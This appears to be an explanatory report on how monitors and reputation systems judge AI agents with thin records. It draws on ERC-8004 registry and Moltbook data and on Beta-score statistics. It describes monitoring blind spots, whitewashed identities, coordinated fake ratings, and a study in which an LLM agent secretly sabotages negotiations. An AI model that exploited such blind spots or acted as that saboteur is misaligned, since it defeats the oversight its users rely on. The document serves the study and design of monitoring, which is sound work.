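# How monitoring systems treat AI agents that rarely interact or leave little trace

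## What does a monitor know about an agent, and why is a thin record a problem?

An AI agent is a software system that plans and takes a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or paying for a service, to reach a goal its user has set. Most agents today run on a large language model. Definitions differ, but most include some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps, according to IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator.

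Agents increasingly deal with parties they have never met. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, connect this change with two open standards. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024) lets agents connect to external tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (April 2025) lets agents find and talk to each other. Anyone who hosts or does business with such an agent has to decide how far to trust it. A monitor is any person or system that observes agents and decides whether to trust, limit, inspect or block them. Examples include a company's security team, a marketplace operator, and an agent choosing a supplier.

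Monitors often reduce an agent's observed behaviour to a number. These numbers are least reliable for agents that are new, rarely active or hard to observe, because monitors have little behaviour to base them on. It is an open question whether monitors penalise honest agents for having a thin record, overlook dangerous ones, or do both.

### The trace, and three agents bidding for a job

A monitor works from an agent's trace, the visible record the agent leaves, because it cannot look up the agent's intentions. The trace can include messages, tool calls (requests to run a search, open a file or use some other program), payments, customer ratings, and sometimes the reasoning that the model writes out before it acts. How much of this exists depends heavily on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 prominent agents.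 Ten provide a detailed log of actions with visible reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve have no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user hits a usage limit.

In an imaginary marketplace where clients hire agents for software work, a client wants a payment program checked for security holes, and three agents bid. The busy agent has finished 500 jobs, 460 of them well. The newcomer joined this morning and has finished none. The specialist audits one rare kind of payment system and has done four jobs in two years, all of them well.

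A record is thin when it holds too little for a monitor to tell with confidence whether the agent is reliable. The newcomer and the specialist both have thin records. A newcomer is an agent whose record is thin because its identity is new. An isolate is an established agent with few or no links to other agents, and the specialist is nearly one.

Even a busy agent may have a thin record on the kind of work a client needs. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a client needs a security audit of a program that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. The other is newer and has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but it has also done 30 security audits, which human experts checked by hand, with an 85% success rate. A single overall score would probably favour the first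 agent, even though it has done at most ten security tasks and only automated scanners checked them.

### Reputation, trust and anomaly scores

A reputation score is a number that summarises what others have reported about an agent, or how they have dealt with it. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd gave the standard account in 2007, for people and online services. Parties rate each other after a transaction, and the combined ratings help the next party decide whether to deal. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead builds a score from real payments on x402, a system AI agents use to buy online services. A seller scores well with a given buyer if other customers of that buyer's existing suppliers also pay the seller. A seller with no such connection gets no score.

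A reputation score can have little to do with honesty. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) studied this on Moltbook, a social platform whose members are AI agents. A language model graded three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters for trustworthiness. The grades had almost no correlation with karma, the platform's reputation score (r = 0.02). Median karma was 117 in the low-graded group and 116 in the high-graded group. Three comments graded by a language model are a rough measure of trustworthiness, but these were the most active commenters, so a lack of activity can't explain the mismatch.

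A trust score is a monitor's own estimate of how likely an agent is to behave well. It can draw on reputation, direct experience and credentials. A client who has hired the specialist twice may trust it a good deal even if nobody else has heard of it. But direct experience tends to be limited. Ramji and colleagues found that 51.1% of the buyer–seller pairs in their data had exactly one payment between them. Credentials establish who an agent is, but not whether its work is good.

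*Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (2026) describes a system that bases a new member's first trust score on who endorses it. The system was tested in a simulation on a trust network from Epinions, a consumer review site, so the data concern people rather than AI agents. A new member whose endorsers mostly had low reputations started with a low score. That may be a sensible guess, but it was made before the member had done anything.

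An anomaly score measures how far an agent's behaviour lies from what the monitor treats as normal. A higher score is worse, and it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the agent. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, for example, learns a baseline of each agent's normal activity and watches for departures from it. It flags an agent that tries to use resources it doesn't usually touch, signs in more often than usual, or tries and fails to open something it has no permission for. Such a system may flag an honest agent that has a new assignment and miss a harmful one that keeps to its routine.

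These scores have no effect until somebody ties a decision to them, usually by setting a threshold beyond which the monitor acts. IMDA suggests alerts for an agent that, for example, repeats a tool call too many times within a set period. The response should fit the alert, so a minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might halt the agent until a person has looked. In Microsoft's system, an administrator can add a rule that blocks any agent at high risk. Microsoft warns that without such a rule, the platform records the risk but keeps issuing access tokens to the agent.

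### Why records are thin

When an agent is new, the monitor has only its prior, which is what it assumes about an agent before seeing any of its behaviour. The difficulty of judging a new agent is called the cold-start problem. Chishti and colleagues describe it as a tension between protecting clients from unreliable entrants and letting legitimate ones build a reputation. The problem can go away with time, but only if somebody hires the newcomer. An agent that looks new may also be an old one, because an operator can drop an identity with a bad record and return under another name, which is known as whitewashing.

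Waiting for a longer record helps much less with the specialist. At two jobs a year, it will need another eight years to reach twenty. Its developer may well have replaced the underlying model several times by then, so the early jobs would have been done by a system that no longer exists. Low demand for an agent's work reflects its clients' needs and is not evidence for or against its honesty.

Other agents leave little trace because their developers built them that way. A developer can confine an agent to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot affect other systems, or let it read a database without changing it. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxing or similar isolation for 9 of the 30 products they examined. An agent like this may work all day and still have no payments, partners or public ratings, so a marketplace that marks it down for its thin record is penalizing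 a safety measure.

Some agents act where the monitor cannot see them. Six of the 30 products in the same index present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, so a website has trouble telling that an agent visited. Monitoring inside a single company can also miss activity. Microsoft's access rules and risk calculations cover only the requests that pass through its directory, the service that checks identities. One of its checks searches the last 30 days of sign-ins for evidence that users reach an agent through the directory. If it finds none, Microsoft says, the platform cannot confirm that the agent enforces the sign-in requirement, and a human owner has to check.

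Blind spots of this kind are probably common. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities from AI researchers in many countries, says that people know little about what autonomous agents do on the web, and that tools for watching agents as they run are mostly confined to individual systems. It adds that developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight. *TrustFlow* (2026) simulates 50 agents, four of them dormant with almost no transactions, and leaves 612 of the 682 links between agents without any content to inspect. Those proportions are the modellers' assumptions about real markets, not measurements.

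The cause of a thin record matters because the same score can mean different things. Suppose an anomaly detector has raised no alerts about four agents this month. The first is new, so the detector had no baseline to compare it with. The second is a specialist that did no work this month, so there was nothing to flag. The third runs in a sandbox and may have been active throughout. Its clean result is decent evidence that it kept to its limits, but not of how it would behave with wider permissions. The fourth works out of view, so its clean result covers only the activity the detector received, which may be none. Recording only "no alerts" for all four loses these differences.

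It can also be hard to tell why an agent's record is thin. From inside a marketplace, an agent that does most of its business on another platform looks the same as one that nobody wants to hire.

### Two errors and one threshold

A monitor can go wrong by treating an honest agent as suspect (a false flag) or a harmful agent as acceptable (a missed deceiver).

To see how they trade off, suppose the marketplace scores its agents from 0 to 100 and admits any agent at or above its threshold. A common rule, the Beta formula, starts every agent at 50, then raises the score after each good job and lowers it after each bad one. The changes get smaller as jobs accumulate. Suppose also that a second newcomer joins the three bidders, and that its operator plans to steal the client's data.

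| Agent | Good jobs | Score | Threshold 90 | Threshold 80 | Threshold 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Busy agent (honest) | 460 of 500 | 92 | admitted | admitted | admitted |
| Specialist (honest) | 4 of 4 | 83 | false flag | admitted | admitted |
| Newcomer (honest) | none yet | 50 | false flag | false flag | admitted |
| Newcomer (harmful) | none yet | 50 | kept out | kept out | missed deceiver |

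With a minimum score of 90, the marketplace rejects a specialist that has never failed and admits an agent that fails about one job in twelve. Lowering the minimum to 80 admits the specialist. Lowering it to 50 admits the honest newcomer, but also the thief. Those two have identical scores, so no threshold can separate them, and the marketplace would need more evidence to tell them apart.

The right threshold for flagging an agent depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A client with $10 million at stake will accept many false flags to avoid one thief. On x402, where the median payment is one cent, a buyer can afford to try a stranger. Microsoft deliberately tunes one of its detections, which looks for stolen sign-in tokens, to produce more false positives than others at the same risk level, because it would otherwise miss some thefts. Microsoft's guidance on that detection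 concerns user accounts, not AI agents, but the tradeoff is the same.

### "Probably bad" and "not known"

The same formula also gives a 50 to an agent that has failed 100 of its 200 jobs. The marketplace has plenty of evidence that this agent is mediocre, but none about the newcomer. Lower scores have the same ambiguity. An agent that has failed its only job scores 33, while one that has failed 40 of 60 jobs scores 34. Most people would call the agent with 40 failures unreliable and want to see more of the other's work.

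A monitor's estimate of an agent can be low because the evidence suggests bad behaviour, or weak because there is too little evidence to be confident either way. It can also be both, as when an agent has failed its only job. A monitor has reason to keep out an agent with a long bad record, but when the estimate is weak, it may do better to look for more evidence or offer the agent a small job where failure would do little damage.

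Well before AI agents had their own markets, Škorić, de Hoogh and Zannone (2014), in *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty*, distinguished a party with no evidence for or against it from a party with overwhelming evidence that splits evenly. They argue that a reputation system should report its confidence next to the score, since some users will accept a high reputation built on a few transactions and others will want more. Their work builds on subjective logic, which divides every opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and adds a base rate, or prior, to fall back on when there is no evidence (*A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks*, 2026).

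*PaTAS* (2025), which applies the same logic to neural networks, justifies the extra parts by claiming that classical probability cannot represent missing knowledge. That is a bit too strong, because a statistician can use a spread of possible probabilities instead of one, but it is a fair criticism of any marketplace that shows its clients a single number.

Monitors that ignore the difference can be too lenient as well as too harsh. Microsoft lets administrators label each agent with an approval status, such as "New" or "In review", and write access rules based on the label. If an organisation hasn't set this up, a newly created agent gets the same access as one that has passed every check.

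## How many AI agents have thin records?

Nobody keeps a census of AI agents. The best counts come from public data on the ERC-8004 registries, where anyone can list or rate an agent, and on the agent forum Moltbook. Most accounts in both places have thin records. These are real accounts, not simulations, but many registry entries have no working agent behind them, and people direct some of the forum accounts.

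### What the ERC-8004 registries record

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a draft standard for listing and rating AI agents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read. It is meant to let agents from different organisations find and choose one another without already trusting each other. An identity registry gives each agent a number and an owner. It can also hold the address of an externally stored file that describes the agent and lists its services. A reputation registry holds ratings, and a validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

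A rating is a number with up to two free-text tags for what it measures, such as "uptime" or "trust". Any account can submit one, except the agent's owner and authorised operators. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent.

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains: Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. Their data run from the launch of the registries (29 January 2026 on Ethereum and a few days later on the other two) to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registrations and no validation registry in use.

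| Blockchain | Registered agents | With any rating | With a rating from an unflagged reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 1,559 (4.8%) | 1,312 (4.1%) |
| BSC | 90,145 | 4,310 (4.8%) | 954 (1.1%) |
| Base | 50,985 | 28,592 (56.1%) | 3,770 (7.4%) |
| All three | 173,473 | 34,461 (19.9%) | 6,036 (3.5%) |

Four in five entries had no rating. Base looks much better than BSC and Ethereum, but most of its ratings came from reviewers whom Xiong and colleagues flagged as probably coordinated. Reviewers act through wallets, which are blockchain accounts, and one person can open any number of them. The researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the account that first funded it, and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. This flagged 59.2% of reviewers on BSC, 73.5% on Ethereum and 90.6% on Base. Without those reviewers' ratings, only 3.5% of registered agents would have any rating.

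Honest reviewers can share a funder, for example when a company pays the first fees for its customers' wallets, so the rule may remove some honest ratings. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On BSC, a single funder links 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. That is about three quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and 73% of them gave the same score, 70.

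The share of agents with a rating from a real customer could well be lower than 3.5%, because an unflagged rating may not come from a customer. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. During the study, only 6.2% of reviewers on Base ever made the kind of payment that x402 uses, although customers may have paid in other ways.

### Placeholders and quiet agents

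Many of the unrated entries are placeholders that somebody created without connecting a working agent, so the table doesn't show that 80% of AI agents are new or rarely work. Registering is cheap and easy to do in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 entries, almost half the total. Platforms also register agents for other people. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

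To find placeholders, Xiong and colleagues checked whether each entry had a file address, whether the address led to a file, whether the file followed the standard's format, and whether it listed at least one service, such as a web page or a Model Context Protocol (MCP) connection. On Ethereum, 53% of entries had no address, compared with 37% on Base and 9% on BSC. Only 3% of entries on Ethereum, 15% on Base and 4% on BSC passed every check.

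An owner can fill in the address later, but few do. On each blockchain, at least 84% of the entries that gained an address after registration did so within a day. An entry that is still empty after a month will probably stay empty.

These checks are useful but rough. The researchers recorded whether a file declared a service, but a declared service may not work. Mass-produced entries can also have tidy files. One description of a trading agent appears in 49,187 entries, more than a quarter of all registrations. And a working agent has little need for a file if its clients already know where to find it.

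Still, entries that pass every check look most like real agents, so they are a fairer group in which to look for quiet ones. Applying the shares above to the registrations gives roughly 12,000 of them. Xiong and colleagues' breakdown of ratings by type of entry shows that 5,267 of these (about 43%) had a rating, but only 1,231 (about 10%) had one from an unflagged reviewer. Some of the other 90% were new, since BSC was still gaining around 1,000 entries a day.

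Placeholders can have ratings too. On Base, 11,800 entries with no file address had at least one rating. That is about 60% of such entries, roughly the same share as among Base entries that declared a service. A rating on Base therefore gave clients almost no evidence that an agent existed.

The study also sorted entries more strictly, by the quality of the file and by whether the owner did anything to the entry after setting it up, such as updating it or answering a review. Only 0.9% did well on both, and the researchers call these "genuine". Another 47.0%, which they call "templated-inert", had a good file but an inactive owner.

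That sorting can misclassify quiet agents. The specialist from the marketplace example does two jobs a year. If its developer wrote a complete file on the first day and never needed to change it, the specialist would be counted as inert, along with thousands of copies of the trading template. The 0.9% is therefore better read as the share of entries that somebody visibly maintains. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard define a single test for whether an entry is live, so clients don't have to guess from signs like these.

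### How little evidence lies behind a score

Agents with ratings tend to have few. They averaged 2.0 ratings on Ethereum, 4.3 on Base and 6.8 on BSC. A few agents with far more ratings, up to 1,552, pull those averages up.

Xiong and colleagues also calculated how many more ratings of 100 an agent would need to raise its average to 90. An agent with n ratings averaging m needs n × (90 − m) / 10 of them, rounded up. An agent with a single rating of 80 therefore needs one rating of 100, while an agent with 50 ratings averaging 80 needs 50.

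On all three blockchains, the median agent needed just one rating, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed five or fewer. The calculation covers only tags that seem to use a scale of 0 to 100 and have at least ten ratings. One rating can be enough either because the agent has very few ratings or because its average is already just below 90. The result therefore measures thin evidence only indirectly, but thin evidence is probably the main reason, since agents have so few ratings.

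If a client hires only agents that score above 90, one stranger's rating can change which agents qualify. Submitting a rating is also cheap, with a median fee of about a quarter of a US cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

The number of ratings overstates the evidence about an agent, because ratings often measure different things. Reviewers choose their own tags and scales. On Base, all 2,946 ratings tagged "trade" are 0, and all 957 tagged "miner-vouch" are 1. Other entries record revenue in the rating field, with values in the thousands. An agent with five ratings under five tags may have only one observation of each quality, and averaging them does not give a meaningful score.

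An agent's ratings on one blockchain don't seem to predict its ratings on another very well either. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BSC, but their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, and the two sets of scores had almost no correlation (0.05). Pooling them would give a monitor more ratings per agent, but not necessarily more information about how reliable each agent is.

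### Other counts of the same registries

New registries start empty, so it matters whether records fill up over time. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) followed the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, all of which joined within eight hours on launch day. Ten weeks later, only 628 of them had a rating. One reviewer had written 645 of the 980 ratings and tagged nearly all of them for trust or for whether the agent was live, which suggests an automated check rather than a customer. 7,856 entries had no file address, and Liu could retrieve readable details for only 72.

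*From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) reanalysed Liu's data and found that only 18 of the 10,000 agents had more than one reviewer. Each of the other 610 rated agents had a reputation record that came entirely from one reviewer. These agents were no longer new, so waiting had done little to build their records. But most were probably placeholders, so the result is weaker evidence of how quickly a working agent can build a record.

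*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by the pseudonymous OB-David on a forum for Ethereum researchers, counted the reviewers each Ethereum agent had up to 9 June 2026. About 95.2% of agents had none, 4.3% had one, and only 35 of some 34,000 had more than four. The roughly 4.8% with at least one reviewer closely matches the share of Ethereum agents that had ratings in Xiong and colleagues' data a month earlier, also 4.8%.

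OB-David describes the roughly 95% as inactive "zombie" agents. A commenter asked whether this was partly a visibility problem, since agents may do most of their work where the blockchain doesn't record it. OB-David agreed that measurement limits were probably significant, especially on Ethereum, where fees are high.

Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the commenter's view in *The Web4 Agent Economy*. They sampled registered agents that list an MCP service and looked up the wallets linked to them. On BSC, 212 of 233 wallets had sent at least one transaction since January, and those 212 had sent an average of 67 each, yet ratings on BSC were very rare. A single transaction shows little activity, since it could be the registration itself, and some of the wallets belong to the agent's owner. Still, an average of 67 suggests that an agent without ratings isn't necessarily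 idle.

Jin and colleagues also have the most recent count, which covers 26 blockchains up to 3 August 2026. They found 386,665 identities and 527,270 ratings, an average of 1.36 ratings per identity. The average differed widely between blockchains, with about 10 on Base and about 0.05 on BSC. Even if every rating on BSC had gone to a different agent, at least 95% of the agents there would have had none.

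The differences between these studies aren't reliable evidence of a trend. Xiong and colleagues counted 29,444 ratings on BSC in May, while Jin and colleagues counted 11,705 in August. The count of Ethereum identities was also lower in August. However, Xiong and colleagues read the events on each blockchain directly, whereas Jin and colleagues took totals from a public registry interface, and the two methods evidently don't count the same things. In both studies, ratings are scarce on Ethereum and BSC and much more common on Base.

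### Activity on Moltbook

Thin records may be less common on forums, where an agent can build up a trace by posting, than in registries, where it has to wait for somebody to rate it.

*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit, the human forum it is modelled on. The study used posts and comments from 27 January to 9 February 2026, roughly Moltbook's first two weeks, on five topics with a community on both sites (consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading, and personal confessions).

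| | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of authors | 5,042 | 81,083 |
| Posted or commented exactly once | about 42% | about 63% |
| Average posts and comments per author | about 15 | about 2 |
| Most by any one author | 4,219 | 216 |
| Share of content from the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Gini coefficient of activity | 0.84 | 0.47 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 when every author contributes equally and approaches 1 when a single author contributes everything.

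Agents on Moltbook were less likely than people to contribute only once, so by this measure thin records are more common among people. Activity was still more unequal on Moltbook, because about 50 agents wrote nearly half of everything. A monitor that learned what is normal from a random sample of posts would learn it largely from those 50 accounts.

"Once" here means once in these five communities within two weeks. An agent that wrote a single comment about philosophy could have written hundreds elsewhere on Moltbook. Some activity elsewhere seems quite likely, as a third of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities. The Reddit figure has the same problem, probably to a greater degree, because the five communities are a tiny part of Reddit. Both percentages probably overstate the share of authors who wrote only once on the whole site.

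A wider count avoids much of this problem. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments from across Moltbook for 40 days, up to 9 March 2026, and observed 120,852 agents. Of these, 53,809 had posted or commented at least five times, including one with 58,995 posts and comments. The other 55% had done so four times or fewer, which leaves a monitor very little to assess.

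The same study reports that 92.7% of the agents with at least five actions had stopped by the end of the data collection. An agent counted as stopped if its last post or comment was more than two days before the end. That cutoff is too short to separate agents that left from agents that post infrequently. An agent that posts once a week would usually count as stopped, even if its behavior hadn't changed. Many agents really had left, since the largest group of them last appeared around 1–2 February, five weeks before the end.

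An agent's activity may also depend little on the agent itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that agents typically join Moltbook through OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent then fetches an instruction file from Moltbook and works through it. When Moltbook redesigned that file at the start of March, posts per day fell by half. A monitor that watched only the agents would have seen thousands of them go quiet at once, for a reason unrelated to their honesty.

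An agent could also write many comments and still have a reputation score that looks like a newcomer's. On Moltbook, 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and the median agent had a karma of 1. The agent with the highest karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts.

### What the counts leave out

Companies run many agents inside their own systems and have little reason to list them in a public registry or sign them up to a forum. None of these studies offers a way to estimate how many such agents exist or how many have thin records. A private agent may well have a detailed log that its owner can read but no record that an outsider can see. Even for registered agents, Xiong and colleagues note that most of the work happens off the blockchain, where they could not observe it.

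These figures also leave out agents that only read. Both Moltbook studies found agents through their posts and comments, so an agent that checked the forum every half hour for a month and never wrote anything would not appear in the activity counts. An agent can also look up other agents' ratings on a blockchain without leaving a record there. The true share of agents with almost no public trace must therefore be higher than these figures, though nobody knows by how much.

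The counts also treat each account as a separate agent with its own history, which is doubtful. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets own 58.5% of registered agents. The 10,000 agents in Liu's dataset belong to 394 wallets, one of which holds 779 agents. A monitor could know a lot about the operator of those 779 agents but have no record for most of them. On Moltbook, Goyal and colleagues could not tell agents that act on their own from agents directed by human operators, so some accounts may be quiet because their operators lost interest.

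None of the studies checked whether agents did the work they promised or harmed a client, so they cannot show whether quiet agents are more or less honest than busy ones. A fuller record is not much reassurance either. Among rated agents on Ethereum, flagged reviewers had rated 81% of those that declared a service, which clients would be most likely to hire, and 9% of those that had no file address. When an agent that declared a service had ratings from both flagged and other reviewers, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings typically lowered its score by about 16 points.

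## What can a handful of observations show about an agent?

On the ERC-8004 registries, rated agents average between two and seven ratings each, depending on the blockchain. Even if every rating were honest, a client could learn little from so few. Formulas from probability theory set fairly exact limits on how much the client could learn, and the limits are the same for people and software. Several recent systems for language-model agents use these formulas, though researchers have tested the systems mostly in simulations and on benchmarks.

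### Short records give extreme averages

Suppose a marketplace admits only agents that have done at least 90% of their jobs well, and an honest agent does each job well with probability 95%, so it should be admitted. After five jobs, however, a single failure leaves it at 80%, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. After 100 jobs, the agent needs 11 failures to fall below the cut-off, which happens only about 1% of the time.

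In between, the risk sometimes rises as the agent does more jobs. One failure in nine jobs gives a success rate of 89%, which is still low enough to trigger a flag, so the chance of a false flag after nine jobs is about 37%, higher than after five. At ten jobs it drops to 9%, because one failure no longer triggers a flag.

An unreliable agent can have a perfect record by luck. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of completing five jobs without a failure, and about a 3% chance of completing ten.

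If an agent succeeds with probability p, its observed success rate over n jobs has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 95% agent, this is about 10 percentage points after five jobs and 2 points after 100. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many jobs.

Small samples can badly distort a ranking of agents by average success rate. Among 1,000 agents that succeed 70% of the time and have done five jobs each, about 168 would have perfect records. Among 1,000 agents that succeed 95% of the time and have done 100 jobs each, about six would. A client who sorted all 2,000 by average would find almost only unreliable agents at the top.

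### The Beta reputation score

The Beta formula, which produced the scores in the marketplace example, reduces this problem. Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed it for online commerce in *The Beta Reputation System*. Let r be the number of good outcomes in an agent's record, s the number of bad outcomes, and p the unknown probability that the agent does a job well.

Before seeing any jobs, the monitor treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, which is known as a uniform prior. For a given p, the probability of seeing r good and s bad outcomes in a particular order is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. By Bayes' rule, the monitor's updated belief in each value of p is proportional to that product. The resulting curve is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, and the score is its mean:

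score = ∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ˢ dp ÷ ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ˢ dp = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The last step uses the standard result that ∫ pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ dp equals a! b! / (a + b + 1)! for whole numbers a and b.

The formula amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. With seven good outcomes and one bad, Jøsang and Ismail get a score of 0.8, which is the mean of the curve. They mistakenly call it the most likely value of p, which is 0.875, where the curve peaks.

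To reach a score of 0.9, an agent needs r ≥ 8 + 9s, where r is its number of successes and s its number of failures. An agent with no failures therefore needs 8 successes, and each failure adds 9 to that number. The specialist, which has succeeded at all four of its jobs and does about two a year, would get there in two more years if it had no failures. If it failed one job along the way, it would need 17 successes, which would take seven more years.

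The uniform prior also underrates good agents, because it treats a newcomer as equally likely to succeed less than half the time or more than half. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026), a system that scores the skills of language-model agents, uses the Beta formula and describes the tradeoff between it and the raw average. The raw average is correct in the long run but noisy, while the Beta score is steadier but biased towards the prior. The Beta score has lower expected squared error for middling success rates, but the raw average can be better near 0% or 100%.

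With five jobs and a uniform prior, the Beta score is a better estimate than the raw average if the agent's true success rate is between about 13% and 87%, and a worse one outside that range. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has an average Beta score of 0.82 after five jobs. In a market where most agents are good, the formula will underrate most newcomers until they build a record.

Developers of language-model systems have adopted the formula with few changes. *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) starts every rating from the uniform prior, because evidence about such agents is sparse and noisy. It also uses the total count behind a rating to measure uncertainty.

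Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested the formula on language-model agents in repeated negotiations. Five agents bargained over a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each game, every agent reported the good and bad behaviour it had seen from the others, and a program converted those counts into Beta scores, which reliably identified the saboteur within a few games. But knowing the saboteur's identity didn't consistently lead to better deals. The scores raised the rate of agreement by up to 23 percentage points, but only when the agents had instructions on how to use them.

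This is encouraging evidence that a short record can be enough, but the rules made every agent leave one, even in a short game. Each had to vote on every proposal the others made and give a public reason. An agent in an open market can go months without leaving a comparable record.

Another scoring method in the same study shows how much small design choices can affect the treatment of missing evidence. The agent rates each counterpart on five measures of obstruction, using default values where there is too little evidence. If the five measures have equal weight, a party that made no proposals, cast fewer than three votes and took part in no narrowly failed round gets a trust rating of 0.7 for that game, whereas the Beta formula would start it at 0.5.

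### Keeping doubt apart from distrust

As described earlier, the Beta score gives 0.5 to both a newcomer and an agent that fails half its jobs. Cormier (2011), in *Seniority as a Metric in Reputation Systems for E-Commerce*, found that reputation models for software agents commonly fail to distinguish newcomers from poor performers. To fix this, Cormier added a measure of seniority based on an agent's age and number of transactions. That helps with newcomers who become busy, but a specialist with few clients would gain seniority slowly.

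Subjective logic avoids the ambiguity by keeping belief, disbelief and uncertainty apart. In the version that matches the Beta formula, the three numbers add up to 1:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The monitor gets a single score by multiplying the uncertainty by the base rate (its prior) and adding the result to the belief. With a base rate of 0.5, this equals the Beta score.

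| Record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No jobs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 100 good, 100 bad | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 4 good, 0 bad (the specialist) | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.83 |
| 99 good, 19 bad | 0.825 | 0.158 | 0.017 | 0.83 |

Jøsang points out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* that reducing three numbers to one loses information, since infinitely many different opinions give the same score. For example, a client can't tell from the score alone how stable it is. If the specialist fails its next job, its score drops from 0.83 to 0.71. The same failure would lower the score of the agent with 99 good jobs and 19 bad ones by less than 0.01.

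The client also can't see the monitor's prior or how much of the score comes from it. With a base rate of 0.2, the specialist would score 0.73, and with a base rate of 0.9 it would score 0.97. The other agent, which has a longer record, would score between 0.83 and 0.84 in both cases. The choice of base rate therefore determines whether the specialist ranks above or below the other agent.

The 2 in these formulas is also a choice. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) calls it the prior weight and explains that a higher value makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence comes in. With a prior weight of 10, the specialist's uncertainty would be 0.71 instead of 0.33.

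Wang and Singh (2007), in *Formal Trust Model for Multiagent Systems*, accept the three-way split but object to how Jøsang measures uncertainty. His measure depends only on the number of observations, so four good outcomes reduce uncertainty as much as two good and two bad. Wang and Singh instead measure how far the Beta curve departs from a flat line, which gives a certainty of 0.54 for four good outcomes and 0.29 for two good and two bad. Certainty also rises with the amount of evidence. Six good outcomes out of eight and 69 out of 98 both give a score of 0.70, but the certainty is 0.46 for the short record and 0.70 for the long one.

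Mixed evidence does leave a wider range of plausible success rates, but for spotting thin records, a plain count is easier to explain and hard to misread. Some systems for AI agents now use one. In *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026), a design for agents that jointly maintain a knowledge base, an agent stays in a newcomer tier with the minimum voting weight until it has had enough interactions, whatever its score. Cairn, the reputation platform proposed in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, returns a confidence value with each score. It gives an unrated agent a score of 0.5 with a confidence of zero, which it treats as "no signal".

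### Four rules applied to three agents

A marketplace that ranks its agents needs a single number for each one. The table compares four ways of getting that number. The example for the third rule assumes that the average success rate across the marketplace is 85%.

| Rule | Busy agent (460 of 500) | Specialist (4 of 4) | Newcomer (no jobs) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw average | 0.92 | 1.00 | undefined |
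| Beta score | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Shrinkage to the group average | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 95% lower confidence bound | 0.89 | 0.51 | undefined (0 by convention) |

The busy agent's score hardly changes, so the choice of rule matters almost entirely for the other two.

Ranking by raw average puts the specialist first. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, criticised shopping sites for ranking items this way, because an item with two positive ratings out of two would outrank one with 100 out of 101. The rule can also be harsh on newcomers, since an agent that fails its first job scores zero.

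*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a program that decides which of two conflicting claims to keep when several agents write to a shared memory. Its basic trust score is the share of an agent's claims that were correct, or 0.5 if the agent has no history. A new agent's first correct claim raises its score from 0.5 to 1. Trust makes up a third of each claim's total score, so this adds 0.17 to the total. A gap of 0.05 is enough to settle a conflict, so if all else were equal, one lucky claim could decide the next dispute.

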